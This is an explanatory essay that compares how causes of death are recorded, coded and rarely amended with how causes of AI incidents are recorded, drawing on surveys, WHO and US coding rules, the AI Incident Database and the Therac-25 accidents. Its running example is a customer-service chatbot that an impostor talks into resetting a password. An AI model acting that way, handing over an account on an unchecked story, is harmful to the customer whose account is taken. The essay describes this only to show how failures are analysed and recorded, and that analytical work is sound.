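# Recording the cause of AI system failures: cause categories, degrees of certainty, and revising a record when new evidence conflicts with it

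## What a cause-of-failure record and a death certificate each contain

An AI incident record is the entry that a company, a regulator or a public database keeps about one event in which an AI system contributed to harm, or nearly did. Readers will want to know why the event happened, so somebody has to write down a cause, often within days and before the evidence is complete. Other people then count, quote and act on that cause, which sometimes turns out to be wrong.

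A death certificate is the permanent legal record of a death and includes a section where a certifier states the cause. Each US state sets a filing deadline, and in some states the family needs the certificate before a burial or cremation. Statisticians also use death certificates to compile national mortality figures. If an autopsy later points to a different cause, the physician should amend the certificate, but almost none of the New York City resident physicians who answered a 2010 survey had ever done so.

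### The chain of causes on a death certificate

The National Center for Health Statistics, the federal office that compiles US death statistics, publishes the current US instructions for certifying deaths in its *Physician's Handbook on Medical Certification of Death* (2023). The treating physician certifies most natural deaths. A medical examiner or coroner, an official who investigates deaths under state law, certifies accidents, suicides and homicides. In either case, the stated cause is the certifier's opinion, and two competent physicians may explain the same death differently.

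The cause-of-death section has two parts. Part I records the causal chain on up to four lines, lettered a to d. The certifier writes the immediate cause, which is the final disease, injury or complication before death, on line a. Line b is for the cause of line a, line c is for the cause of line b, and so on. The lowest line used is for the underlying cause, which is the condition or event that started the chain. The certifier also writes the approximate time from onset to death beside each line. These intervals help check the order, because a condition cannot result from something that began after it. Part II is for contributing factors, which are conditions that helped cause the death but are not part of the chain.

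The center warns against entries that explain little or nothing. "Cardiac arrest" does not count as an immediate cause because it only restates that the person died. "Pneumonia due to malnutrition" is incomplete because it doesn't say what caused the malnutrition.

In one of the handbook's practice cases for the form, a 75-year-old man came to hospital with severe chest pain. He had had arteriosclerotic heart disease, a hardening and narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, for ten years, and had had several episodes of congestive heart failure. Five months earlier, his doctors had found cancer in his caecum, the first part of the large intestine. The cancer had made him anaemic, and his heart was too weak for surgery, so they gave him radiation and transfusions. On this admission, his electrocardiogram showed an acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack), and he died two days later.

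| Place on the form | Entry | Onset to death |
|---|---|---|
| Part I, line a: immediate cause | Acute myocardial infarction | 2 days |
| Part I, line b: underlying cause | Arteriosclerotic heart disease | 10 years |
| Part I, lines c and d | Blank | |
| Part II: contributing factors | Carcinoma of the caecum, congestive heart failure | |

The cancer belongs in Part II because it weakened him without causing the heart disease. The heart failure also belongs there, even though the heart disease caused it, because it was not a step between the heart disease and the heart attack.

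Other deaths leave the certifier a choice. Suppose a diabetic man with chronic ischaemic heart disease (poor blood supply to the heart) dies of pneumonia. The certifier could attribute the pneumonia to the diabetes and list the heart disease in Part II, attribute it to the heart disease and list the diabetes in Part II, or record all three in one chain, with diabetes causing the heart disease and the heart disease causing the pneumonia. The center accepts all three as possible statements and notes that coders would code each differently.

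Certifiers also often list the conditions in the wrong order. For *The quality of medical death certification of cause of death in hospitals* (Hazard, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2017), trained physicians reviewed 4,914 certificates from hospitals in rural Bangladesh against the patients' medical records. They changed the underlying cause on 45.5% of the certificates. The conditions were in the wrong sequence on 31.6%, and only 13.9% needed a new diagnosis. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the reviewers based their corrections on the medical records and rated 72.9% of those records as low quality.

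### Manner of death

A separate field on the certificate gives the manner of death, meaning the circumstances in which the cause arose. For example, if the cause is a skull fracture, the manner depends on whether the person fell, jumped or was pushed. The US form has six boxes: natural, accident, suicide, homicide, pending investigation, and could not be determined. Certifiers use "pending investigation" when they don't have an answer by the filing deadline, and must replace it later. They use "could not be determined" when no answer is possible. The international list, which Global Health Advocacy Incubator (2020) sets out, also includes war and legal intervention, and it separates "unknown" from "undetermined".

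The manner of death recorded can affect an insurance payout, since some life insurance policies pay double for an accident. Yet specialists often disagree about which manner to record. *Death Certificates* (Swain, Ward and Hartlaub, 2005) cites a survey in which 198 experienced medical examiners chose a manner of death for 23 scenarios. More than 90% agreed on only four scenarios, and agreement fell below 60% on six. The examiners all worked from the same scenarios but drew the lines between categories differently, so better evidence would not have resolved their disagreement.

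### From the certifier's words to one counted cause

Mortality tables need a single cause for each death. According to the World Health Organization's page *Cause of death*, an international conference agreed in 1948 to use the underlying cause. The conference chose it because public health works by breaking the chain of events that leads to death, and the best place to break that chain is near the start.

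The certifier's choice of that condition is not final. Under the rules in WHO's ICD-11 Reference Guide, a coder first gives every condition on the certificate a code from the International Classification of Diseases. The coder then follows up to eight steps to find the starting point of the chain, and up to four more to check whether a special rule replaces it with another condition.

The order in which a certifier lists conditions can change the recorded cause of death. In one of WHO's examples, the top line reads "pneumonia", the next "hip fracture and heart failure", and the lowest "tripped on carpet, coronary atherosclerosis". The coder follows the first chain that makes medical sense, reading from left to right, and selects the trip on the carpet, so the death is recorded as an accident. If the certifier writes the same conditions with the heart problems first, the coder selects coronary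 atherosclerosis, and the death is recorded as heart disease.

The special rules can even replace the certifier's underlying cause with the immediate cause. The 75-year-old man's certifier gave arteriosclerotic heart disease, one of the ischaemic heart diseases, as the underlying cause. When a certificate mentions a myocardial infarction alongside ischaemic heart disease, WHO's rules select the infarction, so his immediate cause would be counted. WHO concedes that some of its instructions look wrong from a purely medical point of view, but tells countries not to correct them on their own because that would make the figures impossible to compare. It also recommends storing the certifier's exact words beside the code so that anyone can check the coding later.

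In the US, software codes the causes of most deaths. In June 2022, a system called MedCoder replaced one that had been in use for several decades. The National Center for Health Statistics' *MedCoder* page describes a machine-learning model that assigns codes to the common causes, and an older rule-based program that then picks the underlying cause. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' own *MedCoder* entry, the new system codes over 85% of deaths automatically, up from 70–75% under the old one. People still code complicated certificates and causes that the system often miscodes.

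### AI incident records and their keepers

AI failures have no standard form of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions, classifications and reporting rules and finds that they differ on what counts as an incident and which facts a record should hold. Companies, public databases and regulators also base their records on very different evidence.

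A company's internal record is the post-mortem, a written review of what went wrong and why. The people who write it are in the best position to identify the cause. They can have logs of what users typed and what the system did, the history of changes to its task and permissions, and the documents behind its safeguards and approvals. But one firm may have trained the model, another may host it and a third may have built the product around it, so no single firm sees all the signals. Some harms never appear in a log. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The company also has a stake in which cause it records. Medicine has a similar problem, and some states require physicians to refer deaths from surgical complications or errors to the medical examiner.

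*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how one public database works. Editors collect public source documents, such as news stories and court filings, and attach them to one short entry for each event, usually with a description of about 500 characters. They see a company's logs only if a lawsuit or disclosure makes them public. The entry names the event, its date, the system, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the people or interests harmed. The editors treat all of this as allegation and do not rule on whether it is true. They describe how the AI was involved, but the basic entry has no lines for immediate and underlying causes like those in Part I of a death certificate. Separate classification schemes fill part of that gap for some entries.

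Regulators get their records largely from companies, which report under deadlines, and also follow the press and public disclosures. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. A company has ten days to report a death, two days to report an infrastructure disruption, and fifteen days to report the rest. Any cause it states within two days can hardly be more than a first guess. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

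Organizations that record AI failures do not all collect the same events. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim just before they send money, the AI Incident Database would record a near harm, as long as the sources document it. The EU definition of a serious incident excludes near misses.

### The but-for test

A death certificate is written only after someone has died, but the editor of an incident database must first decide whether an event belongs in it. Atherton and McGregor recommend a but-for test, in which the editor asks whether this particular harm would probably have happened, in much the same way, without the AI system. If not, the system is "implicated" and the event qualifies. The test excludes stories in which an AI company is involved only incidentally. Editors can use it even when they have little evidence, since a news report is often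 enough to answer the question.

Passing the but-for test does not identify the fault, meaning the defect that produced the failure. If a customer-service chatbot that can reset passwords gives an impostor access to a customer's account, the event passes because the theft would probably not have happened in that way without the chatbot. The fault might be that the model accepted a story it should have rejected, that an engineer gave it more authority than the design called for, or that an identity check elsewhere in the software had stopped working. Each of these passes its own but-for test, and so does the impostor. The test finds conditions that the harm needed, and any event has many of those, just as the hip fracture in WHO's example needed both the carpet and the walk across it.

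There may also be no fault. In the voice-cloning case, the software did exactly what its makers built it to do, but the event still qualifies.

Blame is a separate question. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that "implicated" does not mean that the system was solely responsible, that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. The developer, the deployer, an operator or a user may be responsible, or several of them at once. A record that gives only the result of the but-for test therefore does not yet state a cause, and "AI system implicated" is not a finding.

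### What people do with a recorded cause

Death certificates serve many purposes. Health officials use statistics from them to set priorities and direct research money. Executors need the certificate to settle an estate, and insurers and pension funds use it to decide what they owe. Swain and colleagues add that it can be evidence in court. It also gives the family an explanation of the death.

Recorded causes of AI failures have a similar range of uses, and each requires something different from the record. Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need as much detail as possible about the link in the causal chain that they can change. People counting failures across companies need detail less than they need every certifier to choose the cause by the same rule, which is why WHO keeps rules that physicians dislike. Courts and regulators want to know what each party did and how good the evidence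 is. The public wants a plain answer soon, and for the hijacked account that might be "the chatbot was tricked". This could be true and still not tell engineers whether to retrain the model, cut its permissions or repair the identity check.

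## How physicians record uncertain causes and how rarely they update them

A US physician who is unsure why a patient died can write "probable" or "presumed" before a cause on the death certificate, or enter "undetermined". Only about one in five of the New York City hospital doctors who answered the 2010 survey knew this, and about one in 35 had ever amended a certificate.

### The New York survey

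*Survey of New York City Resident Physicians on Cause-of-Death Reporting, 2010* (Wexelman, Eden and Rose, 2013) reports the results of an anonymous 32-question survey. Residents are qualified doctors still training in a specialty, and in most teaching hospitals they complete the death certificates. The researchers emailed the survey to the directors of all 70 of the city's residency programmes in internal medicine, emergency medicine and general surgery, and asked them to forward it to their residents. They received answers from 521 residents in 38 programmes. About a third of the residents (178) had completed at least 11 certificates in the previous three years. Some residents skipped questions, so the totals below vary.

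| What residents reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that they could write "probable", "presumed" or "undetermined" | 94 of 451 | 20.8% |
| Had ever amended a certificate when later information, such as a laboratory result, became available | 13 of 451 | 2.9% |
| Had ever written a diagnosis that they believed was not the true cause | 238 of 490 | 48.6% |
| Had felt unable to enter the most accurate diagnosis because hospital staff said it was not acceptable | 243 of 450 | 54.0% |
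| Believed that the reporting system was accurate | 160 of 480 | 33.3% |

The residents who had completed 11 or more certificates had a lower opinion of the system. Only 22.7% of them called it accurate, and 58.4% had written a cause they did not believe, though they had had more opportunities to do so.

Another question asked residents why they had ever listed a condition other than the one they thought most appropriate. Of the 476 who answered, 88 said that this had never happened to them. The other 388 could tick several reasons:

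| Reason | Share of the 388 |
|---|---|
| The system would not accept the cause they thought correct | 76.8% |
| Staff in the hospital's admitting office told them to put something else | 40.5% |
| The medical examiner told them to put something else | 30.7% |
| They did not know why the patient died and took their best guess | 24.5% |
| They did not know the patient, or had taken the patient over from another team | 20.4% |
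| They put down something that would be easily accepted | 17.8% |

Asked which diagnosis they most often used instead, 64.6% named cardiovascular disease, 19.5% pneumonia and 12.4% cancer.

The 76.8% is a share of 388 residents (82% of 476), not of the 238 who had written an untrue cause. The wording probably explains why the first group is larger. A resident who wrote "pneumonia" because the system seemed to refuse "septic shock" might think pneumonia was a true cause but not the most appropriate one.

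### What the 2.9% measures

The amendment figure is a share of residents, not of certificates that needed changing. A resident whose certificates were all correct counts the same as one who ignored a laboratory result. In addition, more than a third of the respondents were in their first year after medical school and had had little time to amend anything.

Even so, a lack of errors probably doesn't explain why amendments were rare. On average, the residents estimated that the immediate cause they had written was right in 69.9% of cases. Those who had completed 11 or more certificates estimated 66.3%, which would mean three or four wrong immediate causes for every 11 certificates. But a doctor can doubt a cause without ever receiving new evidence, so these answers don't show how many amendments the residents should have made.

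The sample is also weak. In the participating programmes, an average of 19% of residents responded, and in one programme only 2% did. Wexelman and colleagues acknowledge that residents with strong feelings about death certificates may have been more likely to respond, and that people remember bad experiences better than routine ones. Both problems could inflate the share who reported writing a false cause. They are less likely to explain the low amendment figure, because residents who care enough to answer a survey about certificates are probably more likely than others to have corrected one.

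No later survey appears to have repeated the question. The closest figure to an amendment rate comes from specialists. *Amended Cause and Manner of Death Certification* (Croft, Lathrop and Zumwalt, 2005) covers cases handled from 1997 to 2002 by forensic pathologists at New Mexico's Office of the Medical Investigator, who investigate deaths for the state. The pathologists amended the cause or manner of death in 108 cases, or 0.86% of the total, on average just under four months after the original certificate. Toxicology results prompted 40 of the 109 amendments (one case had two), and concerns from relatives or others close to the case prompted 23.

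The New Mexico figure can't be compared directly with New York's, though it looks even lower, because the two measure different things. The New Mexico figure is a share of cases, and Croft and colleagues left out every certificate that a pathologist had first marked "pending" because more evidence was coming. The rate among the remaining cases may be low because the first answer was usually right. No figure seems to exist, for New York or anywhere else, for how often hospital physicians amend a certificate after later evidence contradicts it.

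### How often the recorded cause is wrong

Autopsies give some idea of how many death certificates later evidence would change. McComish, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Misclassification of causes of death among a small all-autopsied group*, compared the underlying cause on 268 death certificates with the one in the autopsy report. The deaths came from a research programme that follows former US nuclear workers and arranges an autopsy for every volunteer who dies. This avoids a common problem with such comparisons, since hospitals tend to choose puzzling deaths for autopsy. The two causes fell in the same broad disease group, such as cancers or diseases of the circulatory system, in 74.6% of cases.

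All 268 people had an autopsy, but certifiers did not use the findings for at least 114 of the death certificates. Of these, 64.0% matched the autopsy report, compared with 86.8% of the 53 certificates that did use the findings. The researchers could not tell whether the findings were used for the other 101. Some certifiers may never have received the report. The deaths go back to 1969, so the study provides little evidence about current practice, but it does show that a certificate can stay unchanged for years after new evidence exists.

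Agreement was lower among older patients in Tokyo. Mieno, Tanaka and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification*, examined 450 deaths at a geriatric hospital, where two pathologists had determined the cause from the autopsy and the clinical records. The disease code on the certificate exactly matched the pathologists' finding in 47.6% of cases, and the broad category matched in 69.6%. Exact agreement was 80.8% for certificates that listed cancer, 54.7% for heart disease and 8.8% for pneumonia.

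A death certificate can list the right diagnoses but give the wrong underlying cause because the conditions are in the wrong order. This was the usual problem in the Bangladeshi hospitals. Hazard and colleagues report that, for adult stroke deaths, 42.5% of certificates needed reordering and only 9.7% needed a new diagnosis. The physicians who misordered the conditions already had the evidence they needed but didn't understand the form well enough. Misuse of the form is common in the US too. Wall, Huang and colleagues (2005) report in *Factors associated with reporting multiple causes of death* that certifiers made so many mistakes on the form that the national coding system selected a different underlying cause 30–40% of the time.

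When there is little evidence, physicians also disagree about the purpose of the death certificate. For *Provider reported challenges with completing death certificates*, Morgan, Andrew and colleagues (2022) gave 14 doctors and nurse practitioners in rural New England the same deliberately vague case, an unwitnessed death in a patient with a history of cancer. For the immediate cause, three wrote cardiac arrest, two cardiovascular disease, two colon cancer, two cerebrovascular disease (such as a stroke) and one respiratory failure. Three said they could not tell and would request an autopsy, and one gave no cause.

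Eight of the 14 regarded the certificate as a legal document or as research data, and preferred an answer that was certain to be true, even one as broad as "cardiac arrest". The other six thought of it as something for the family or the medical record, and preferred a specific diagnosis even if it might be wrong. Morgan and colleagues point out that "probable" or "likely" is acceptable in such cases. Either word would have let these six give a specific diagnosis without overstating the evidence. The answers show how the same facts can lead to different records, though 14 people at one institution are too few to establish how common each view is.

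### Heart disease as a default diagnosis

When resident physicians in New York City recorded a cause of death other than the one they believed correct, they usually chose cardiovascular disease, which the city's statistics had long overstated. *Impact of a Hospital-Level Intervention to Reduce Heart Disease Overreporting* (Al-Samarrai, Madsen and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of 2003 death certificates with hospital charts that found the certificates overstated deaths from coronary heart disease by 91%. The excess was 51% for patients aged 35 to 74 and 137% for those aged 85 or older.

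Heart disease is a convenient guess because it is common and can kill without warning. One participant in the New England focus groups reported being asked to attribute sudden or unwitnessed deaths to cardiovascular disease in any man over 50, and in any woman over 60 with a history of high blood pressure. Morgan and colleagues object that this is circular, because physicians choose heart disease for being common in the statistics, and their certificates then go into the next year's statistics.

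Coding software can add to the excess of deaths attributed to heart disease. In the randomized trial *Natural causes*, 42 primary care physicians received a death certificate to complete for a patient who had died of undetermined natural causes. Of the 40 included in the analysis, 62.5% gave a non-specific underlying cause, as federal guidance recommends. After the national coding software processed the 40 certificates, only 27.5% still listed a non-specific cause, and 60% listed heart disease.

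The default diagnosis varies from place to place, though. In Tokyo it was pneumonia, which physicians gave as the underlying cause of 57 deaths. Pathologists attributed only 22 deaths to pneumonia, and only 10 of those were among the physicians' 57. Heart disease was under-recorded there, with 53 deaths on the certificates against 67 after autopsy. Among the American nuclear workers, 18 certificates wrongly gave a circulatory disease, more than for any other group of diseases, but another 31 missed one that the autopsy had found. A default diagnosis therefore inflates the total for one disease and hides deaths from other causes, and physicians who use it can still miss real cases of that disease.

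*An Intervention to Improve Cause-of-Death Reporting* (Madsen, Thihalolipavan and colleagues, 2012) describes how New York City's health department reduced the share of deaths attributed to heart disease at eight hospitals where it was unusually high. Officials showed senior staff how their figures differed from the city's, checked a sample of certificates against patients' charts, and gave a 45-minute training session at each hospital. The share fell from 68.8% in early 2009 to 32.4% in early 2010, and was 33.7% a year later. At the city's other hospitals, it fell only from 26.6% to 24.4% over the first year.

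Al-Samarrai and colleagues found that as the share of deaths attributed to heart disease fell at the eight hospitals, the share attributed to cancer rose from 11% to 16%, and the share attributed to influenza and pneumonia rose from 4% to 11%. After adjustment for age, the heart disease share there was almost the same as elsewhere in the city, which suggests that the new certificates were more accurate. But the department did not check them against charts. When it separately investigated a rise in influenza and pneumonia deaths across the city in January 2010, it found that 40% of them had another cause. Some physicians may have started recording influenza and pneumonia by default instead of heart disease.

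### Why physicians enter a cause they doubt

Most residents did not know that they could write "probable", which would be enough to explain why few did. Wexelman and colleagues do not report whether the 94 residents who knew the terms had written fewer false causes, so it is harder to say how many this ignorance produced. The *Natural causes* trial offers limited evidence. Half the physicians wrote the cause in their own words, and half chose from a list that included "undetermined natural causes". Of those who wrote freely, 52% gave a non-specific cause, compared with 74% of those with the list. With so few physicians, the difference could be due to chance. Still, about half gave a non-specific cause without being offered one, so ignorance of the option cannot fully explain the false causes.

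Only 21.5% of residents in the survey had taken the city's online course, and their answers did not differ significantly from other residents' answers. This is weak evidence against training, because the survey asked whether residents had *ever* written an untrue cause, and the course became compulsory only in January 2010. A resident who wrote one in 2008 and took the course two years later would still have answered yes. The results at the eight hospitals are better evidence because they come from the certificates, but they cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of senior staff's attention.

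Residents said the main obstacle was a system that rejected the correct cause of death. The health department disputed part of this in *Improving Quality of Cause-of-Death Reporting in New York City* (Madsen and Begier, 2013). In 2008 it had added automatic checks to the electronic certificate. One required physicians who entered septic shock, a dangerous collapse in blood pressure caused by infection, to also enter the condition that had led to it, such as a urinary tract infection. Physicians took the error message to mean that septic shock was not an acceptable cause. In the survey, 70% of residents said they had been forced to list another cause for a patient who died of septic shock. The department later let physicians override the message.

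The check had a sensible purpose, since recording only septic shock does little to help prevent the next death. But a resident who did not know where the infection had started, or that "probable urinary tract infection" was allowed, had no obvious way to pass the check honestly. People filling in an AI incident record would be tempted to make the same substitution if its cause field rejected vague entries and gave them no way to mark a specific one as uncertain.

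But the automatic checks cannot explain New York's excess of recorded heart disease deaths. The eight hospitals had attributed between 60% and 71% of deaths to heart disease in the first half of every year since 2000, long before the checks existed. Instructions from other people may have mattered more. Admitting staff had told 157 residents to record a different cause, and the medical examiner had told 119 to do so. Madsen and Begier say that the medical examiner's office screens the cause of death before every cremation, and that the department had worked with the office to make their advice consistent.

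Handover between staff has less support as a general explanation, though it clearly matters in some cases. Of the 388 residents, 79 gave it as a reason. A doctor who comes on shift as a patient is dying may have to certify the death from another team's notes. In the survey, 95 residents said they had guessed, but it does not show how many of those guesses followed a handover.

### Why physicians do not go back

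The survey did not cover why residents had never amended a certificate. The best-supported explanation from other sources is that physicians have little reason to look at a certificate again once it is filed.

The order of work is one reason physicians rarely update certificates. *Cause of death and the autopsy rate in an elderly population*, a Dutch study, notes that physicians mostly complete the certificate before the autopsy conclusions are available. *An Investigation of the Validity of Death Certification of Cancer* describes the same sequence in English hospitals decades earlier and attributes the failure to amend certificates to it. Unless someone passes the autopsy report on, as *Place and cause of death among people with chronic neurological diseases* reports is routine in Bavaria, the finding and the certificate can remain in separate files.

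Physicians may also feel that they already know enough. For *Causes of Death and Physicians' Knowledge‐Producing Responsibility*, Sundberg and Gröndal (2026) interviewed 35 Swedish physicians about how they decide on a cause of death. For patients who were old or terminally ill, the physicians generally relied on the diagnoses already in the record, and general practitioners often described this as guessing. One of them said of a weakening cancer patient found dead at home: "What does it matter if there was a small myocardial infarction?" The physician would still record the cancer.

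Physicians did want to know the cause when a death was unexpected. An oncologist gave the example of a woman of about 35 whose heart suddenly stops while she is on standard chemotherapy for breast cancer. The oncologist would want to know whether the drugs had damaged her heart and whether the team had missed something. Chest surgeons, who operate on patients they expect to save, said they almost always went to watch the autopsy. Yet even these physicians wanted the answer mainly for themselves, for future patients and for the family, and one said that a correct certificate was not necessarily the point.

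Sundberg and Gröndal found many of their interviewees through personal contacts, and they caution that physicians may describe a death as expected only after it has happened. They studied how physicians choose a cause of death but didn't examine how physicians amend it later. But if physicians investigate to treat the next patient better, they can learn what they wanted to know without amending the death certificate.

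*Test of an Electronic Program to Query Clinicians About Nonspecific Causes Reported* (Korin, Das and colleagues, 2014) describes how New York City's health department asked physicians for more detail about causes of death they had recorded. The test took place at a hospital that had reported unusually many deaths from unspecified pneumonia. Pneumonia usually follows some other illness, so the department wrote to the certifying physician about each such death in the first seven months of 2012, 29 in all, and asked what had made the patient vulnerable. City rules required an answer within five working days, but 12 of the 29 messages needed a reminder, and the last six answers came only after officials pressed the hospital's managers. The hospital amended 28 of the 29 certificates.

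A physician from the department then read the patients' charts. All 29 charts contained information that would have changed the recorded cause, so the physicians had not needed to wait for new evidence. But only three of the 28 amended causes received the same disease code as the reviewer's. Twelve amendments named the organism that caused the pneumonia but left out the illness that had made the patient vulnerable to it. Korin and colleagues attribute some of the inaccuracy to the hospital's decision to have one chief resident answer every query instead of the doctors who had signed the certificates. Many of the city's certifiers are trainees who rotate between hospitals, so the doctor who remembers the patient may have left by the time a question arrives.

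## How finding a software fault differs from diagnosing a death

An engineer who has kept a program and its inputs can run a failure again, change one thing and see whether the program still fails. This technique, called replay, can settle questions that a physician certifying a death has to answer by judgement, because no one can rerun a patient's last week without the infection. Replay works less well for AI systems than for ordinary software, because AI systems' outputs vary from run to run, companies change or retire the models, and the logs often have gaps.

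### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

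Suppose an update broke the identity check behind the chatbot that gave an impostor a customer's account. The broken check is the fault. It stays dormant as long as everyone who asks for a new password is the real customer. When the impostor asks, the fault becomes active and the system marks the impostor as verified, which is the error. The failure occurs when the chatbot hands over the account. If a second check had blocked the reset, there would have been an error but no failure. If the stolen account also unlocks a payment service, the chatbot's failure becomes a fault for that service, which can lead to an error and a failure there.

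The chain resembles Part I of a death certificate, with the failure on the top line and the fault on the lowest. But unlike a patient's disease, which ends when the patient dies, a software fault remains until someone repairs it. An incident record therefore needs to show whether anyone has repaired the fault.

Software failures also often have several faults behind them. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an attack from outside can do harm only if the system already has a weakness that lets it in, so the impostor and the broken check both belong in the record. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" mean that a fault is somebody's conclusion from the evidence, just as the cause on a death certificate is the certifier's opinion.

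### Testing a cause by changing one thing

In the but-for test, an editor imagines the event without the AI system. With replay, an engineer can sometimes run that test for real. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes an automatic way to do this, called delta debugging. The method starts with a working version of a program, a later version that fails, and a list of the changes between them. It applies some of the changes to the working version, runs a test, and repeats the process to narrow down which changes cause the failure.

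In Zeller's simplest example there are eight changes, and number 7 causes the failure:

| Test | Changes applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Works |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails |
| 3 | 5, 6 | Works |
| 4 | 7, 8 | Fails |
| 5 | 7 | Fails |

Five tests are enough, although eight changes can be combined in 256 ways. The method can also find changes that cause a failure only in combination. If the program fails only when changes 3 and 6 are both present, it works with either half of the changes alone. The method then keeps changes 5 to 8 in place while it searches the first half and finds change 3, and keeps changes 1 to 4 in place while it searches the second half and finds change 6. Removing either change would stop the failure, so a record that named only one would look correct but mislead the next engineer.

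Some combinations of changes produce a program that won't run. Zeller counts these tests as "unresolved", neither a pass nor a fail, and the method then tests smaller groups of changes. He used it when a new release of GDB, a debugging tool, no longer worked with software he had written. The new release differed from the old one by 178,000 lines, and his prototype found the single change responsible within a few hours.

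The method identifies a cause only relative to the version that worked. A change can cause a failure by triggering an older fault elsewhere in the program, and undoing the change then hides that fault without repairing it. If two changes can each cause the failure on their own, the method finds one, and the engineer has to undo it and search again for the other. A useful record therefore names the working version, the change and the test, so readers can see exactly what the engineer established.

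The National Center for Health Statistics accepts three different causal chains for the diabetic man who died of pneumonia, since nobody can rerun his last years without the diabetes. An engineer with three candidate chains can often test them by replaying the failure. An incident record should therefore include a field that death certificates don't need, stating whether anyone tried a replay and what happened.

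A replay that doesn't reproduce the failure is much weaker evidence than one that does. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which engineers can activate at will, from elusive ones, which depend on rare combinations of inputs and internal conditions. Most faults that remain in large, complex software after development are elusive.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. AECL relied on software for safety checks that hardware had performed on earlier models. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed the software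 is incomplete.

In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice because the machine often paused for no serious reason. The same thing happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single dose.

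AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected a brief failure in a microswitch that reported the position of the turntable, the part that moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. They changed the design, and AECL told hospitals the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL wrote that it could not "be firm on the exact cause".

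The hospitals had been given AECL's 100,000-fold figure, and it affected how one of them recorded the next accident. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip after treatment. The staff considered chemotherapy and her heating pad as causes, and X-rayed the pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff settled on "cause unknown". Their physicist later explained that they had not believed it was an overdose because of the safety devices AECL had added, and cited the letter containing the 100,000-fold claim.

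The breakthrough came after two accidents in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, an operator there typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, quickly corrected the entry and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died of the overdose five months later. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and AECL suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

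This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54. The overdose occurred only if the operator edited the entry quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could do it reliably. An AECL engineer phoned the next day to say he couldn't reproduce the problem, and succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

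The fault was in how parts of the program shared the operator's entries. One part read the type of beam and set up the beam to match, and another moved the turntable. If the operator changed the entry after the first part had read it, the turntable could move into position for electrons while the beam was still set for X-rays, which need about 100 times the current. This mismatch was the error, and the overdose was the failure. The machine at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, so the fault had probably been dormant until an experienced operator became fast enough to activate it.

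When different clinics simulated the malfunction, the doses varied enormously because the software adjusted the beam's pulse rate differently on each machine, so nobody can say exactly how much radiation each patient received. Nobody reproduced the Hamilton accident. Leveson and Turner conclude that software was "probably" responsible, reasoning from a similar case as a physician does. The machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident at Yakima that investigators attributed to a software error.

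### One fault in many copies

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the same fault in an older machine, the Therac-20. Its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped blowing for months. Borger worked out that the students were editing their entries in unusual ways. The fault had killed patients in Texas, but the Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off, so in Chicago the fault only blew fuses.

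Copies of a program share the same fault, whereas two people who die of the same disease each have their own case of it. Once someone identifies a fault while investigating one incident, every other record that involves the same software may need another look, including those marked "cause unknown". Finding those records is easiest if the fault has its own entry, to which each incident record can link. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme already provides such entries in cybersecurity, giving each publicly known software vulnerability a standard identifier.

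AI products make this more pressing because so many people use the same model. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, note that even a low rate of false answers can affect thousands of users of a popular chatbot. The database's editors have proposed the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI systems as one already on file. An editor has to know the cause to apply the term. Reports of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical details needed to tell one fault from another, so grouping them as variants could put several different faults under one label.

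### Where to stop

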